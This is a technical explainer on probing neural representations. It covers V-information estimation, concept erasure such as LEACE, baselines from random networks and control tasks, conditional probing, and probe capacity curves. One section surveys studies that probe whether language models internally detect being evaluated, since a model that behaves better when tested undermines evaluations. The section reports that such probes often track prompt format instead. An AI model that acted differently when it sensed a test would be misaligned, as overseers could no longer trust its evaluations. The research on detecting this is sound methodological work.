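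Shuffling can't detect every leak between training and test data. If scans of one patient end up on both sides of the split, a probe can identify the patient and reproduce the label from training. Shuffling labels scan by scan breaks this link, so the null shows no sign of the leak, and the gain measured with the real labels is inflated. Keeping all of a patient's scans on one side of the split prevents this. A shuffled null also doesn't show whether the network's training put the information in the representation. The random-network baseline tests that.

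### A bound on the estimation error

Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how far an estimate from N examples can be from the true V-information. The estimate here, Î_V, comes from the best predictors in the family for those same examples, with and without the input. If every log probability that the family can assign lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

|I_V(Z→Y) − Î_V(Z→Y)| ≤ 4·R_N(G_V) + 2B·√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

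G_V is the set of functions that give each predictor's log probability for the true answer. R_N is the Rademacher complexity of G_V, which measures how well its functions can fit noise, in the form of random plus and minus signs attached to N examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The other term accounts for chance variation in which examples are sampled. The estimate is reliable when the predictor family is simple, its losses are bounded and there is plenty of data.

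The bound explains why V-information is easier to estimate than mutual information. If the family contains all possible predictors, as it does for mutual information, the complexity term no longer shrinks as the sample grows. But the bound is too loose to serve as an error bar in a typical probing study. Suppose the probe never gives the true answer a probability below 0.7%, so that B is 5 nats, and we want 95% confidence from 5,000 examples. The luck term alone is 0.38 nats, or 0.55 bits, which is more than the entropy of a 90/10 label. Reducing it to 0.01 bits would take about 15 million examples. The bound also assumes that we have found the best predictor in the family for the sample, which is realistic for a linear probe but not for a large neural network. Held-out loss and shuffling are more informative about a particular result.

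### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure edits a representation so that predictors can no longer recover a chosen concept, such as a person's gender, from it, while changing as little else as possible. The curve for that concept should then lie on the baseline.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, define successful concept erasure in terms of V-information. A representation guards a concept against a family of predictors if none of them beats the best constant forecast. They call the loss of that forecast the "trivially attainable loss", which is the no-information baseline. They prove that a representation guards a concept against linear predictors for every convex loss, including log loss, if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the concept.

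One direction of the proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output for the class's average vector. With a convex loss, replacing a class's varying outputs with their average never increases the expected loss. If all classes have the same average vector, this replacement turns the predictor into a constant one that does at least as well. In the simplified Othello vectors, both numbers average ½ for black discs and for white discs, so colour is linearly guarded even though no one erased it.

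LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new vectors. It rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, removes the directions that correlate with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, it removes a single direction. After Belrose and colleagues applied it to BERT's vectors for short biographies, linear classifiers could predict gender only at chance, while accuracy at predicting profession dropped from 79.3% to 77.3%.

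They also erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models to test how much the models depend on it. The loss of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. For three of the four models in the Pythia family, the loss after erasure was higher than that of a predictor that ignores context and uses only each token's frequency. Missing information alone can't explain a loss above that baseline, since a model could still predict from token frequencies. The erasure evidently also disrupted other computation, so the rise in loss doesn't measure only how much the models rely on parts of speech.

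The guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe trained and tested on that data must score exactly at chance, so this common check gives no evidence about new data. The averages of new vectors can still differ a little. For a concept with a strong linear signal, the squared size of the remaining difference grows in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used for fitting. Scores on the fitting data therefore understate what a probe can recover from new data, whereas training scores usually overstate it.

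He and colleagues found another gap when the reader already knows something related to the concept. They used 19,237 chest X-rays, where the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube. Ranking patients by diagnosis alone places a random patient with a tube above a random patient without one about 89% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the vectors predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone did, but the vectors still contained information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that, as long as diagnosis and tube are associated, no edit can remove the linear signal both overall and within each diagnosis while keeping the vectors linearly useful for the diagnosis. Someone who releases such vectors has to decide whether the baseline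 is a reader who knows nothing or one who knows the diagnosis.

### What nonlinear probes recover

Erasing a concept against linear probes keeps the curve at zero only up to linear capacity. If a family of probes gains nothing, neither does any smaller family inside it, but a larger family still might. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, report that a quadratic predictor can still recover information about a concept after LEACE, which equalises the class averages but can leave differences between classes in how the representation's coordinates vary together.

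The network's own later layers can also use such differences. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied a network that estimates the distance of galaxies from images and brightness measurements. They applied LEACE to the output of the network's first block to erase how spread out a galaxy appears, but they could decode it again after the next block. That block had apparently turned information that a linear probe couldn't use into a form that it could, much like the decryption in the RSA example. Belrose and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem, so they erased part-of-speech information at every layer in sequence.

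Training against a stronger adversary doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Xu and colleagues tested representations that earlier methods had trained to hide attributes such as race or gender from a particular family of neural networks. On three standard datasets, the methods worked against that family, but other families extracted more information about the attributes. A representation can thus be at the baseline for one family and well above it for another of similar power.

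Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without destroying other information, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the concept could be encrypted in the representation, and an erasure method would have to break the encryption to find it. Later methods accept some destruction or add assumptions. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) introduces LEOPARD, which keeps only a chosen number of dimensions. The fewer it keeps, the harder the concept is to recover, and in some settings probe accuracy falls to nearly random. Varying the number of dimensions therefore traces a trade-off curve, with that number as the capacity.

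*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) criticises earlier nonlinear methods for offering only limited guarantees. Its method trains an encoder to produce a representation independent of the concept, and a decoder to rebuild the original vector from this representation and the concept's value. If the independence is exact, the representation contains no Shannon information about the concept, so no predictor of any capacity can learn anything about the concept from it. A finite training run can only approximate independence, so checking the result still requires probes of increasing capacity on new data.

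## Comparisons with random networks, random labels and surface features

If a probe beats the no-information baseline, the target is recoverable from the representation, but the gain could have several explanations. The network may have learned the property during training. Its vectors may just preserve the input, and the probe may have computed the property from that. The probe may have memorised an answer for each word, or the labels may correlate with something superficial, such as the layout of the text. Three stronger comparisons help to separate these explanations.

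| Comparison | What stays the same | Score to subtract | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | Inputs, architecture, labels, probe | The probe's score on an untrained copy of the network | Whether the probe memorised words, and which features it used |
| Random labels | Vectors, probe, set of possible answers | The probe's score when each word has a random label | Whether training put the information into the vectors |
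| Surface features | Examples, labels, probe family | The score from the surface features alone | Any surface feature missing from the baseline |

### Random networks

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) trained probes on LSTM encoders, networks that process a sentence word by word and update a vector at each step. Some encoders had been trained on a task such as translation or language modelling, and others still had their random starting weights. A probe with 1,000 hidden units used the vector at each word to predict one of 45 part-of-speech tags or one of 1,327 supertags, which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. For comparison, a lookup table gave each word its most common tag in the training data. The table shows accuracy at the encoders' first layer. The trained encoder is a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

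| Labelled data for the probe | Tags: lookup | Tags: untrained | Tags: trained | Supertags: lookup | Supertags: untrained | Supertags: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

The untrained network comes within three points of the trained one on part-of-speech tags when the probe is trained on all the data. The untrained network's vectors are random mixtures of the current word and its neighbours, and a probe with enough examples can learn which tag goes with which mixture. A probe trained on 1% of the data has seen too few mixtures to do this, and it does worse than the lookup table.

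To test this explanation, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to name a neighbouring word from the vector, choosing among about 1,000 fairly common words. Probes on the untrained encoders did better than probes on any trained one. An untrained network's vectors therefore contain a lot of information about the input, unlike a no-information baseline. The same was true of the Othello network with random weights.

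In terms of usable information, the comparison measures

I_V(Z_trained→Y) − I_V(Z_random→Y)

The difference between a trained encoder's score and an untrained one's measures how much training changed what the probe family can recover, and it can be negative. Autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, reached at most 93.1% on part-of-speech tags with all the data, less than the untrained encoder. With 1% of the data they reached 79% to 82%, more than the untrained encoder. Training had made the tags easier to learn from a few examples and slightly harder to predict from many, so a researcher who compared the two encoders at only one data size would have missed one of these effects.

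Researchers also have to compare trained and random networks at each layer and for each probe size. Earlier studies had found that the first layer of translation networks predicts parts of speech better than the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in untrained networks, with 93.7% for the first layer and 90.5% for the second, so the architecture alone can produce it.

### Random labels

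Even on a trained network, a probe may do little more than recognise words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to answer "verb" whenever it is given the vector for *walk*, without using the word's role in the sentence. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how easily a probe can do this.

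The control task assigns each distinct word a random tag, with common tags more likely, and gives every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever its role. If *walk* is assigned "adjective", it is labeled an adjective throughout the training and test text. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help predict these labels. The probe has to identify each word and memorize its tag, so at best it can label every word that appeared in the training text correctly and guess the rest.

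A shuffled null assigns a label to each example separately, so nothing the probe memorises carries over to new text. In a control task, every occurrence of a word gets the same label, so a probe that memorises well also scores well on held-out sentences. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The table shows their results for the first contextual layer of ELMo.

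| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, limited to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Linear, no limit | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

(One passage in the paper seems to give 45 units instead of 10 for the smaller hidden layer.)

As capacity grows from the first row to the last, accuracy on the real tags hardly changes, while accuracy on the random tags rises by almost 29 points. The extra capacity mostly helps the probe memorise. Dropout was the usual way to restrain a probe at the time, but it didn't help. Even with dropout, the large nonlinear probe scored 93.4% on the random tags. A smaller hidden layer, fewer training sentences and a penalty on large weights each made the probes more selective, though only at some settings.

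Selectivity depends on how hard the control task is. For a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the correct answer in Hewitt and Liang's control was the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The simplest probe had a higher selectivity, 6.6, but a lower accuracy on the real task, 89.0%. Selectivity is useful for comparing probes or layers on one task, but much less useful for comparing results from different tasks.

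Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's two contextual layers with an untrained network that received the same word vectors.

| Representation | Linear: real tags | Linear: selectivity | One hidden layer: real tags | One hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 | 97.1% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 97.3% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 97.0% | 8.8 |

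Going by accuracy alone, the second layer gained almost nothing from training. But the linear probe's accuracy on random tags is about 65% on this layer and 76% on the untrained network, so words are harder to identify from the second layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that a probe on this layer must get its accuracy from something other than word identity. This inference is plausible but indirect, because a control task measures how well a probe could memorise words, and the probe may not have relied on memorisation to the same extent for the real tags.

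Pimentel and colleagues object to the design of control tasks. Real words such as *love* are ambiguous, but a control task gives each word only one label. The ideal probe for such a task has no trained parameters. It looks up the label that the word had in the training data and gives the most common label for words it hasn't seen. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and they ask why memorising should be penalised when knowing a language involves memorising many words. The objection is fair if the question is how much the vectors contain, but it is weaker if the question is whether the network has computed anything about a word from its sentence, because a memorised list of words could account for most of the score.

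### Selectivity and information gain

Pimentel and colleagues proposed a control that alters the representation instead of the labels. A control function replaces each vector with a stripped version, such as a vector for the word without its context. The information gain is the mutual information between the tag and the full vector minus that between the tag and the stripped vector. They estimate it as the difference in log loss between probes trained on the two kinds of vector. For English parts of speech, BERT's gain was 0.16 bits over fastText vectors and 0.41 bits over one-hot vectors, which only identify the word. In Basque, BERT did slightly worse than fastText but still gained 0.44 bits over one-hot vectors. Both baselines identify the word, so the two gains would be equal with perfect probes. But fastText vectors already reflect which words behave alike in a large body of text, while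 the probe on one-hot vectors has to learn this from its own training data.

In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz argue that selectivity and information gain are equivalent as criteria for choosing a probe. The argument starts from the fact that a probe's log loss is H(Y) − I(Y;Z) + D, where D is the penalty for the probe's imperfection. Write C for the random label in a control task and D_C for the probe's penalty on that task. If C is independent of the vector Z, then

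loss on C − loss on Y = I(Y;Z) + [H(C) − H(Y)] + (D_C − D)

The bracket doesn't depend on the probe. Now write S for the stripped vector and D_S for the penalty of the probe that uses it. The estimated information gain is

loss from S − loss from Z = I(Y;Z) − I(Y;S) + (D_S − D)

The term I(Y;S) doesn't depend on the probe either, and it is zero if S is pure noise. Each criterion then estimates the same mutual information, with an error made up of a constant and the difference between two penalties. If researchers use the same probe settings throughout, those differences should be similar, so both criteria should select the same probes.

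The argument needs selectivity in log loss, whereas Hewitt and Liang defined it in accuracy. It also needs control labels that are independent of the representation, and theirs are not. Averaged over all possible draws of random tags, the tags have nothing to do with the vectors. But a probe trains on a single draw, in which the label is a fixed function of the word. If the vector identifies the word, it also determines the label, so H(C|Z) is zero and the difference becomes

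loss on C − loss on Y = D_C − D − H(Y|Z)

The mutual information I(Y;Z) is no longer a separate term. The main remaining term is D_C, the probe's difficulty in learning arbitrary labels, which is what Hewitt and Liang wanted to measure. Pimentel and colleagues' control functions also depart from the ideal case, because the stripped vector still identifies the word and I(Y;S) is large. Their gain measures what context adds. The equivalence holds for idealised versions of the two controls, but the versions people use measure different things.

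The experimental support is weaker than the paper's claim that the criteria "highly agree" suggests. Zhu and Rudzicz tried over 10,000 probe settings in English, French and Spanish and ranked them by accuracy-based selectivity and by information gain in log loss. The rank correlations were 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They point out that switching one criterion from accuracy to log loss gives similarly low correlations, between 0.06 and 0.18. This shows that the choice of score matters at least as much as the choice of control. The derivation covers the case where both criteria use log loss, but none of the three pairs they tested fits that case.

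### Surface features

Probing word vectors and a representation separately, then subtracting the accuracies, can misstate what the representation adds to word identity. Hewitt's *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* gives an example in which a sentence uses *record* both as a noun and as a verb. A probe on the word vectors, which carry no context, gets 75% of the part-of-speech tags right, missing one use of *record*. A hypothetical representation encodes the tag only where a word departs from its usual part of speech, and a probe on it gets 25%. Subtracting gives −50 points, although the representation supplies exactly what the word vectors lack. A probe that sees both gets every tag right, 25 points more than a probe on the word vectors alone.

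Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turned this into a general method. One probe receives the baseline features B, padded with zeros to keep the input the same size. Another receives B together with the representation Z. The difference in log loss estimates the conditional V-information:

I_V(Z→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,Z)

If B is empty, this is ordinary V-information. The true value can't be negative if the family satisfies optional ignorance, which here means that predictors can ignore either input.

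Subtracting the result of separate probing, H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|Z), from the conditional value leaves

H_V(Y|Z) − H_V(Y|B,Z) = I_V(B→Y|Z)

This is the usable information that the baseline has and the representation lacks. Separate probing counts it against the representation and conditional probing doesn't.

Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo with linear probes, using ELMo's context-free word vectors as B. The table gives the results in bits.

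| Target | Separate, layer 1 | Separate, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 17 tags | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the first layer's lead shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. About half of the lead was therefore information that the word vectors already supply and that the second layer has made harder to use. Hewitt and Liang had suspected something like this from the selectivity figures, and conditional probing confirms part of it, although the first layer stays ahead. (For sentiment, the conditional value at layer 1 is slightly lower than the separate one. That can't happen with the best possible probes, so it must come from training or sampling error.)

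The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, a language model with 12 contextual layers. Separate probing shows part-of-speech information declining in the later layers. Under conditional probing, only the part already present in the word vectors fades, while the rest persists much deeper into the network. Conditional probing also shows smaller differences between layers for grammatical relations, but the two methods show the same trends for named entities and sentiment.

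A positive result means only that the probe family could not get this information from B, because computation on B can also create usable information. More importantly for a sufficiency curve, conditioning removes only the features that the researcher puts into B.

### When the labels follow the format

Results in studies of evaluation awareness can depend heavily on an unlisted feature. These studies examine whether a language model internally distinguishes a test from ordinary use, because a test is misleading if the model behaves better when tested. A common method is to train a linear probe to separate benchmark questions from real users' requests. But benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, and users' requests rarely do, so the probe may be detecting the layout.

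In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's format from whether it was a test. Besides using benchmark questions and casual requests, Devbunova collected test material in a casual format and had a language model rewrite users' requests as benchmark questions. Two probes read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The standard probe was trained on only the first two kinds of prompt, and the paired probe on all four. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as "evaluation" at layer 24.

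| Probe | Test, benchmark format | Test, casual format | Real request, casual format | Real request, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's predictions follow the format almost perfectly. Prompt length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets. A formal tone can't explain it either, since the probe almost never predicted "evaluation" for requests in academic language without the benchmark layout.

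No choice of probe capacity would have revealed the problem. In the standard training data, the format F determines the label Y, so H(Y|F) = 0, and any probe that can read the format from the vectors can bring its loss close to zero. The curve reaches its ceiling at the first such probe and stays there, even if larger probes could find a subtler signal. A shuffled null doesn't help, because shuffling breaks the link between label and format too. Conditional probing with F as the baseline gives zero whatever the network represents, because F already predicts every label. That result at least shows that researchers can't answer the question with this data. They need examples in which format doesn't determine context.

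The paired probe may have succeeded by learning to recognise the sources of its texts instead of the idea of being tested. Its casual test items are opening lines from MuTual, a dataset of dialogues for testing reasoning, and its real requests come from a collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova describes the MuTual items as a proxy and notes that the study covers only linear probes on one model.

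Instead of training a probe on labelled test cases, some studies average the activations over prompts that announce an evaluation and over prompts that suggest ordinary use, and take the difference as a direction. They then measure how well it separates new prompts. This method has no capacity setting to vary, but the direction depends on how the prompts are worded. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, put identical task text into 36 combinations of wordings and computed a score for each on four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with size, and both of their correlations lie within this range. Four models are few for a correlation, but Noël also found both positive and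 negative correlations in two other model families.

Noël then checked how well surface features separate test prompts from real ones in the set of 400 on which many of these studies compute their scores. A classifier given only which words occurred in a prompt ranked a random test prompt above a random real one 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using prompt length alone gave 59.5%. A high score on these prompts is therefore weak evidence that a direction captures more than surface features, though this result doesn't prove that the directions rely on vocabulary.

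Noël also adapted the control task to directions computed without training. The original method averages the difference in activations between the two prompts in each pair. The control randomly flips the sign of each difference, which removes any consistent meaning from the direction. These meaningless directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. One reason is that the score uses the best of a few dozen layers and gives equal credit for separating the prompts in reverse, so even a random direction has many chances to score well. These results don't rule out that models represent being tested, and Noël draws conclusions only about the measurement.

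One response is to control the wording of the prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in whether they suggest a test or ordinary use. That should remove the format problem from the direction, but not the dependence on wording, which Noël found even when the task text was identical to the byte. A study therefore also needs several sets of wordings. Noël estimates that a reliable comparison between models takes about nine sets, even on the charitable assumption that the models differ as much as published scores imply.

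Testing on several datasets can expose the same weakness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compares ten probes on a model organism, a model that researchers have deliberately given the trait they want to study. The probes predicted whether the model would output a particular marker. On the same ranking measure, one direction built from contrasting prompts scored 93.1% on one benchmark but below 50% on another. Its median over four benchmarks was 48.5%, compared with 66.1% for the best probe.

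## Building the curve step by step

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, plot a probe's loss on test data against the probe's capacity and call the result a loss-capacity curve. A sufficiency curve uses the same losses, but subtracts them from the no-information baseline and usually divides by the largest attainable gain. The full procedure is:

1. Fix the target and the loss. Freeze the network, compute the representation of every example, and divide the examples into training, validation and test sets. Keep related examples, such as scans of one patient, in the same set.
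2. Choose a series of probe families in order of capacity. Each family should contain every constant forecast and every probe in the family before it.
3. Train probes from each family on the training set, trying several settings such as the learning rate.
4. For each family, keep the probe with the lowest validation loss.
5. Measure that probe's loss on the test set. Call it L(c), where c is the capacity.
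6. Forecast the training set's label frequencies for every test example. The loss of this forecast is the baseline, L₀, and the gain is L₀ − L(c).
7. Divide the gain by L₀ − L*, where L* is the ceiling, the loss that counts as a perfect score.
8. Repeat steps 3 to 7 with other random seeds, and plot the mean and an interval at each capacity.
9. Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled labels, and plot this null on the same axes.

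Step 4 needs its own validation set because the lowest of many noisy losses is low partly by chance. With 1,000 test examples, a measured gain can easily be off by 0.03 bits. If the errors were independent, a researcher who tried 100 settings and reported the one with the lowest test loss could overstate the gain by about 0.08 bits. In practice, the overstatement is smaller because the errors are correlated, since the same examples are hard for every probe.

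Eastwood and colleagues measured their curves on about a million photographs of a robot arm. Probes predicted seven factors, such as the object's colour and the camera's height. The researchers used 295,000 photographs for training, 16,000 for validation and 726,000 for testing, and plotted 95% confidence intervals over three seeds. For factors with discrete values, their baseline was a random guess, which often sets the baseline loss too high but is harmless here. The number of photographs equals the number of possible combinations of factor values, 1,036,800, so every value of a factor should be equally common.

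An interval over seeds shows how much the result depends on the probe's random starting weights. Every seed uses the same test examples, so the interval doesn't include the error from sampling those examples unless they are resampled too. The best way to compare two representations is to take the difference in loss on each test example and put the interval around the average difference, since a hard example tends to raise both losses.

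### A worked example

Let A and B be two fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let the target Y be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Y is also a fair coin flip, so the baseline is 1 bit. We compare three representations: the two bits A and B, a noisy copy of Y that is wrong 10% of the time, and pure noise. The table gives the best possible results for a linear probe and for a probe that can also use the product of its inputs.

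| Representation | Gain, linear | Gain, with product | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, with product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits | 0 | 1 bit | 75% | 100% |
| Noisy copy | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 90% | 90% |
| Noise | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The linear logistic probe computes a score s = w₀ + w₁A + w₂B and converts it to the probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)) that Y = 1. As in the simplified Othello vectors, A and B each average ½ for either value of Y. Because these averages are equal, no linear probe can beat the best constant forecast, by Belrose and colleagues' result on concept erasure. Here that forecast is 50%, with a loss of 1 bit.

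Given the product AB, the probe can compute Y as A + B − 2AB. The score w(A + B − 2AB − ½) is w/2 when Y is 1 and −w/2 when Y is 0, so the loss is log₂(1 + e^(−w/2)), which is 0.18 bits at w = 4 and approaches 0 as w grows. Adding a product doesn't help with the noisy copy, because the copy is a single bit and equals its own square.

A linear rule can predict Y from the two bits with 75% accuracy, even though the linear probe's gain is zero. The rule "answer 1 if A + B is at least 1" is wrong only for (1,1). When it answers 0, Y is certainly 0, and when it answers 1, Y is 1 two times in three. Forecasting those probabilities would gain 0.311 bits, but a linear score can't produce them. If the score is very low at (0,0) and moderate at (0,1) and (1,0), it must be very high at (1,1), where Y is 0. For example, the score A + B − ½ classifies 75% of cases correctly but has a log loss of 1.13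 bits, worse than ignoring the input.

The linear probe therefore recovers half of the attainable gain in accuracy, from 50% to 75% out of a possible 100%, but none of the gain in log loss. The results differ because using a threshold to turn a score into an answer is itself a nonlinear step.

### Ways to order the probes

Researchers have used several capacity indices, and the same two bits produce a different curve under each of them.

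| Index | What grows | Gain from the two bits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden width | Units in one hidden layer | 0 if linear, 0.311 with one unit, 1 with two | Training may miss the best weights |
| Tree depth | Questions a decision tree asks in a row | 0 at depth 1, 1 at depth 2 | Each question concerns a single number |
| Random features | Fixed random functions of the vector, read by a linear probe | Varies with one or two, 1 with three | Depends on the draw |
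| Rank | Directions a linear probe can read | 0 | Few values if there are few possible answers |
| Weight norm | Size of a linear probe's weights | 0 | Depends on the scale of the vectors |
| Number of inputs | Numbers a linear probe can read | 0 | Depends on which numbers it reads |
| Polynomial degree | Numbers multiplied together | 0 at degree 1, 1 at degree 2 | The number of weights explodes |

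The kind of probe can matter as much as its size. Eastwood and colleagues used neural networks with two hidden layers, forests of 100 trees with maximum depths from 1 to 32, and linear classifiers on 16 to 131,072 random features. One of their representations encoded all the factors exactly, but each number in it was a mixture of every factor. A linear probe can undo this mixing in one step, and its loss was close to zero. The smallest forests and random-feature probes did not reach near-zero loss. A tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it has to approximate a slanted boundary with a series of steps.

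Researchers limit a linear probe's rank by making it compress the vector into a few numbers before it scores the answers. The rank can't exceed the number of possible answers, so a yes-or-no target leaves almost no range to vary it over. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021), which presents the probing tool Probe-Ably, uses the nuclear norm instead because it takes a wider range of values. This norm is the sum of the weight matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix scales its input along each of its independent directions.

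In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) trained 50 linear probes with a limit on the rank and 50 with a penalty on the nuclear norm for each combination of language, representation and task. A rank limit removes some predictors from the family, while a penalty keeps them all but makes training prefer small weights, so the paper describes the penalty as changing the probe's bias and not its capacity. The norm also depends on the scale of the representation. If every number in the representation is ten times larger, weights a tenth of the size give the same predictions, so representations should have the same scale before anyone compares them by nuclear norm.

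In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, the much simpler fastText and one-hot vectors beat BERT on parts of speech at every value of the nuclear norm. One-hot vectors were best for the simplest probes in all five languages. Pimentel and colleagues call it nonsensical to conclude that one-hot vectors encode more linguistic structure. They explain that a very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, which one-hot vectors supply directly. The comparison also seems to favour one-hot vectors because the norm leaves out some of the capacity. The study trained a vector for each word together with the probe, but the norm covers only the weights that read those vectors.

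*Pareto Probing* also uses a complexity measure that works for any kind of probe. It trains each probe on randomly shuffled labels and measures its accuracy on those training examples. Unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control task, each occurrence of a word gets its own label, so the probe can only memorise. Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 networks per case, with zero to five hidden layers. On parts of speech and grammatical relations, networks that memorised little did as well as those that memorised a lot, so the curves were nearly flat.

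Another approach is to limit how many numbers the probe takes as input. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on at most k neurons from seven language models to detect more than 100 properties of text, such as whether it is French or Python code. Finding the best set of neurons quickly becomes hard as k grows, because there are more than 11 billion ways to choose 3 neurons from 4,096. For small k, Gurnee and colleagues used an algorithm that can find a provably optimal set. For larger k, they repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained the probe.

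To save time, they first discarded neurons whose average activation differed little between the two classes. This filter can remove useful neurons. If one neuron equals the target plus noise and another equals the noise alone, subtracting the second from the first recovers the target exactly, but the filter would discard the second because its average is the same in both classes. Under Xu and colleagues' measure, that information is usable by a linear probe, but the filtered curve would not include it.

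Mohr and van Rijn call a plot of performance against the number of inputs a feature curve, and note that it is hard to define because some inputs are more informative than others. The curve also depends on the coordinates. Rotating the vectors changes what each coordinate means but not what an unrestricted linear probe can recover. Gurnee and colleagues chose neurons because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which makes individual neurons more likely to have a meaning of their own. *H-Probes* (2026), a study of how language models represent tree structures, instead gives the probe the directions along which the vectors vary most. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the probe improved until it had 50 of these directions. Ordering by variance gives a fixed sequence but ignores the target, which may lie along a direction in which the vectors hardly vary. *Probe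 with Participation Trophies* (2026) points to methods that order a representation's dimensions by importance.

### Nested families and wide representations

If each family contains the one before it, the best attainable loss cannot rise along the curve. Deeper trees meet this condition because they can stop splitting early. Random features meet it only if the researcher keeps the old features when adding new ones. Adding a hidden layer can violate it. For example, if the target has 17 possible tags, a network that passes the vector through a layer of 10 units cannot express every linear probe, so moving from a linear probe to this network is not a pure increase in capacity.

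A direct connection from the input to the output restores the nesting, but it also moves the curve. For the XOR bits, two hidden units are necessary without this connection. With it, one unit is enough, because

Y = A + B − 2·max(0, A + B − 1)

A researcher who reports hidden width alone would therefore leave out a detail that decides where the gain begins.

Counting parameters does not allow a fair comparison between representations of different widths. Eastwood and colleagues compared several representations, including one of 10 numbers and one of 512. A linear probe for one numerical factor has 11 weights on the narrow vector and 513 on the wide one, including the constant. If the points are in general position, a linear classifier on d numbers can fit any yes-or-no labels of d + 1 points, so the wide vector lets the probe fit far more noise. The horizontal axis in *DCI-ES* counts only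 the parameters beyond those of a linear probe, so the two linear probes appear at the same capacity. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that this favours wide representations. When they compared autoencoder representations of 5 to 500 numbers, the wide ones had a much lower loss at the linear end of the curve.

This advantage is sometimes real, because a wider vector can be easier for a probe to use. Appending the product AB to the two XOR bits widens the vector from two numbers to three and adds no new information, but it raises the linear probe's gain from 0 to 1 bit. A separate shuffled null for each representation shows how much the extra width adds to overfitting. Projecting every representation to the same width removes the difference in parameter count, but it may discard some information about the target.

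### When the measured curve falls

A measured curve can fall even if the families are nested. The larger probe may have fitted noise, or training may have failed to find its best weights. The training loss helps to tell these apart. If the larger probe has a lower training loss but a higher test loss, it has overfitted. If its training loss is higher than the smaller probe's, the optimisation has failed, because the smaller probe's solution was available to it. (This test assumes the same penalties for both and no early stopping.)

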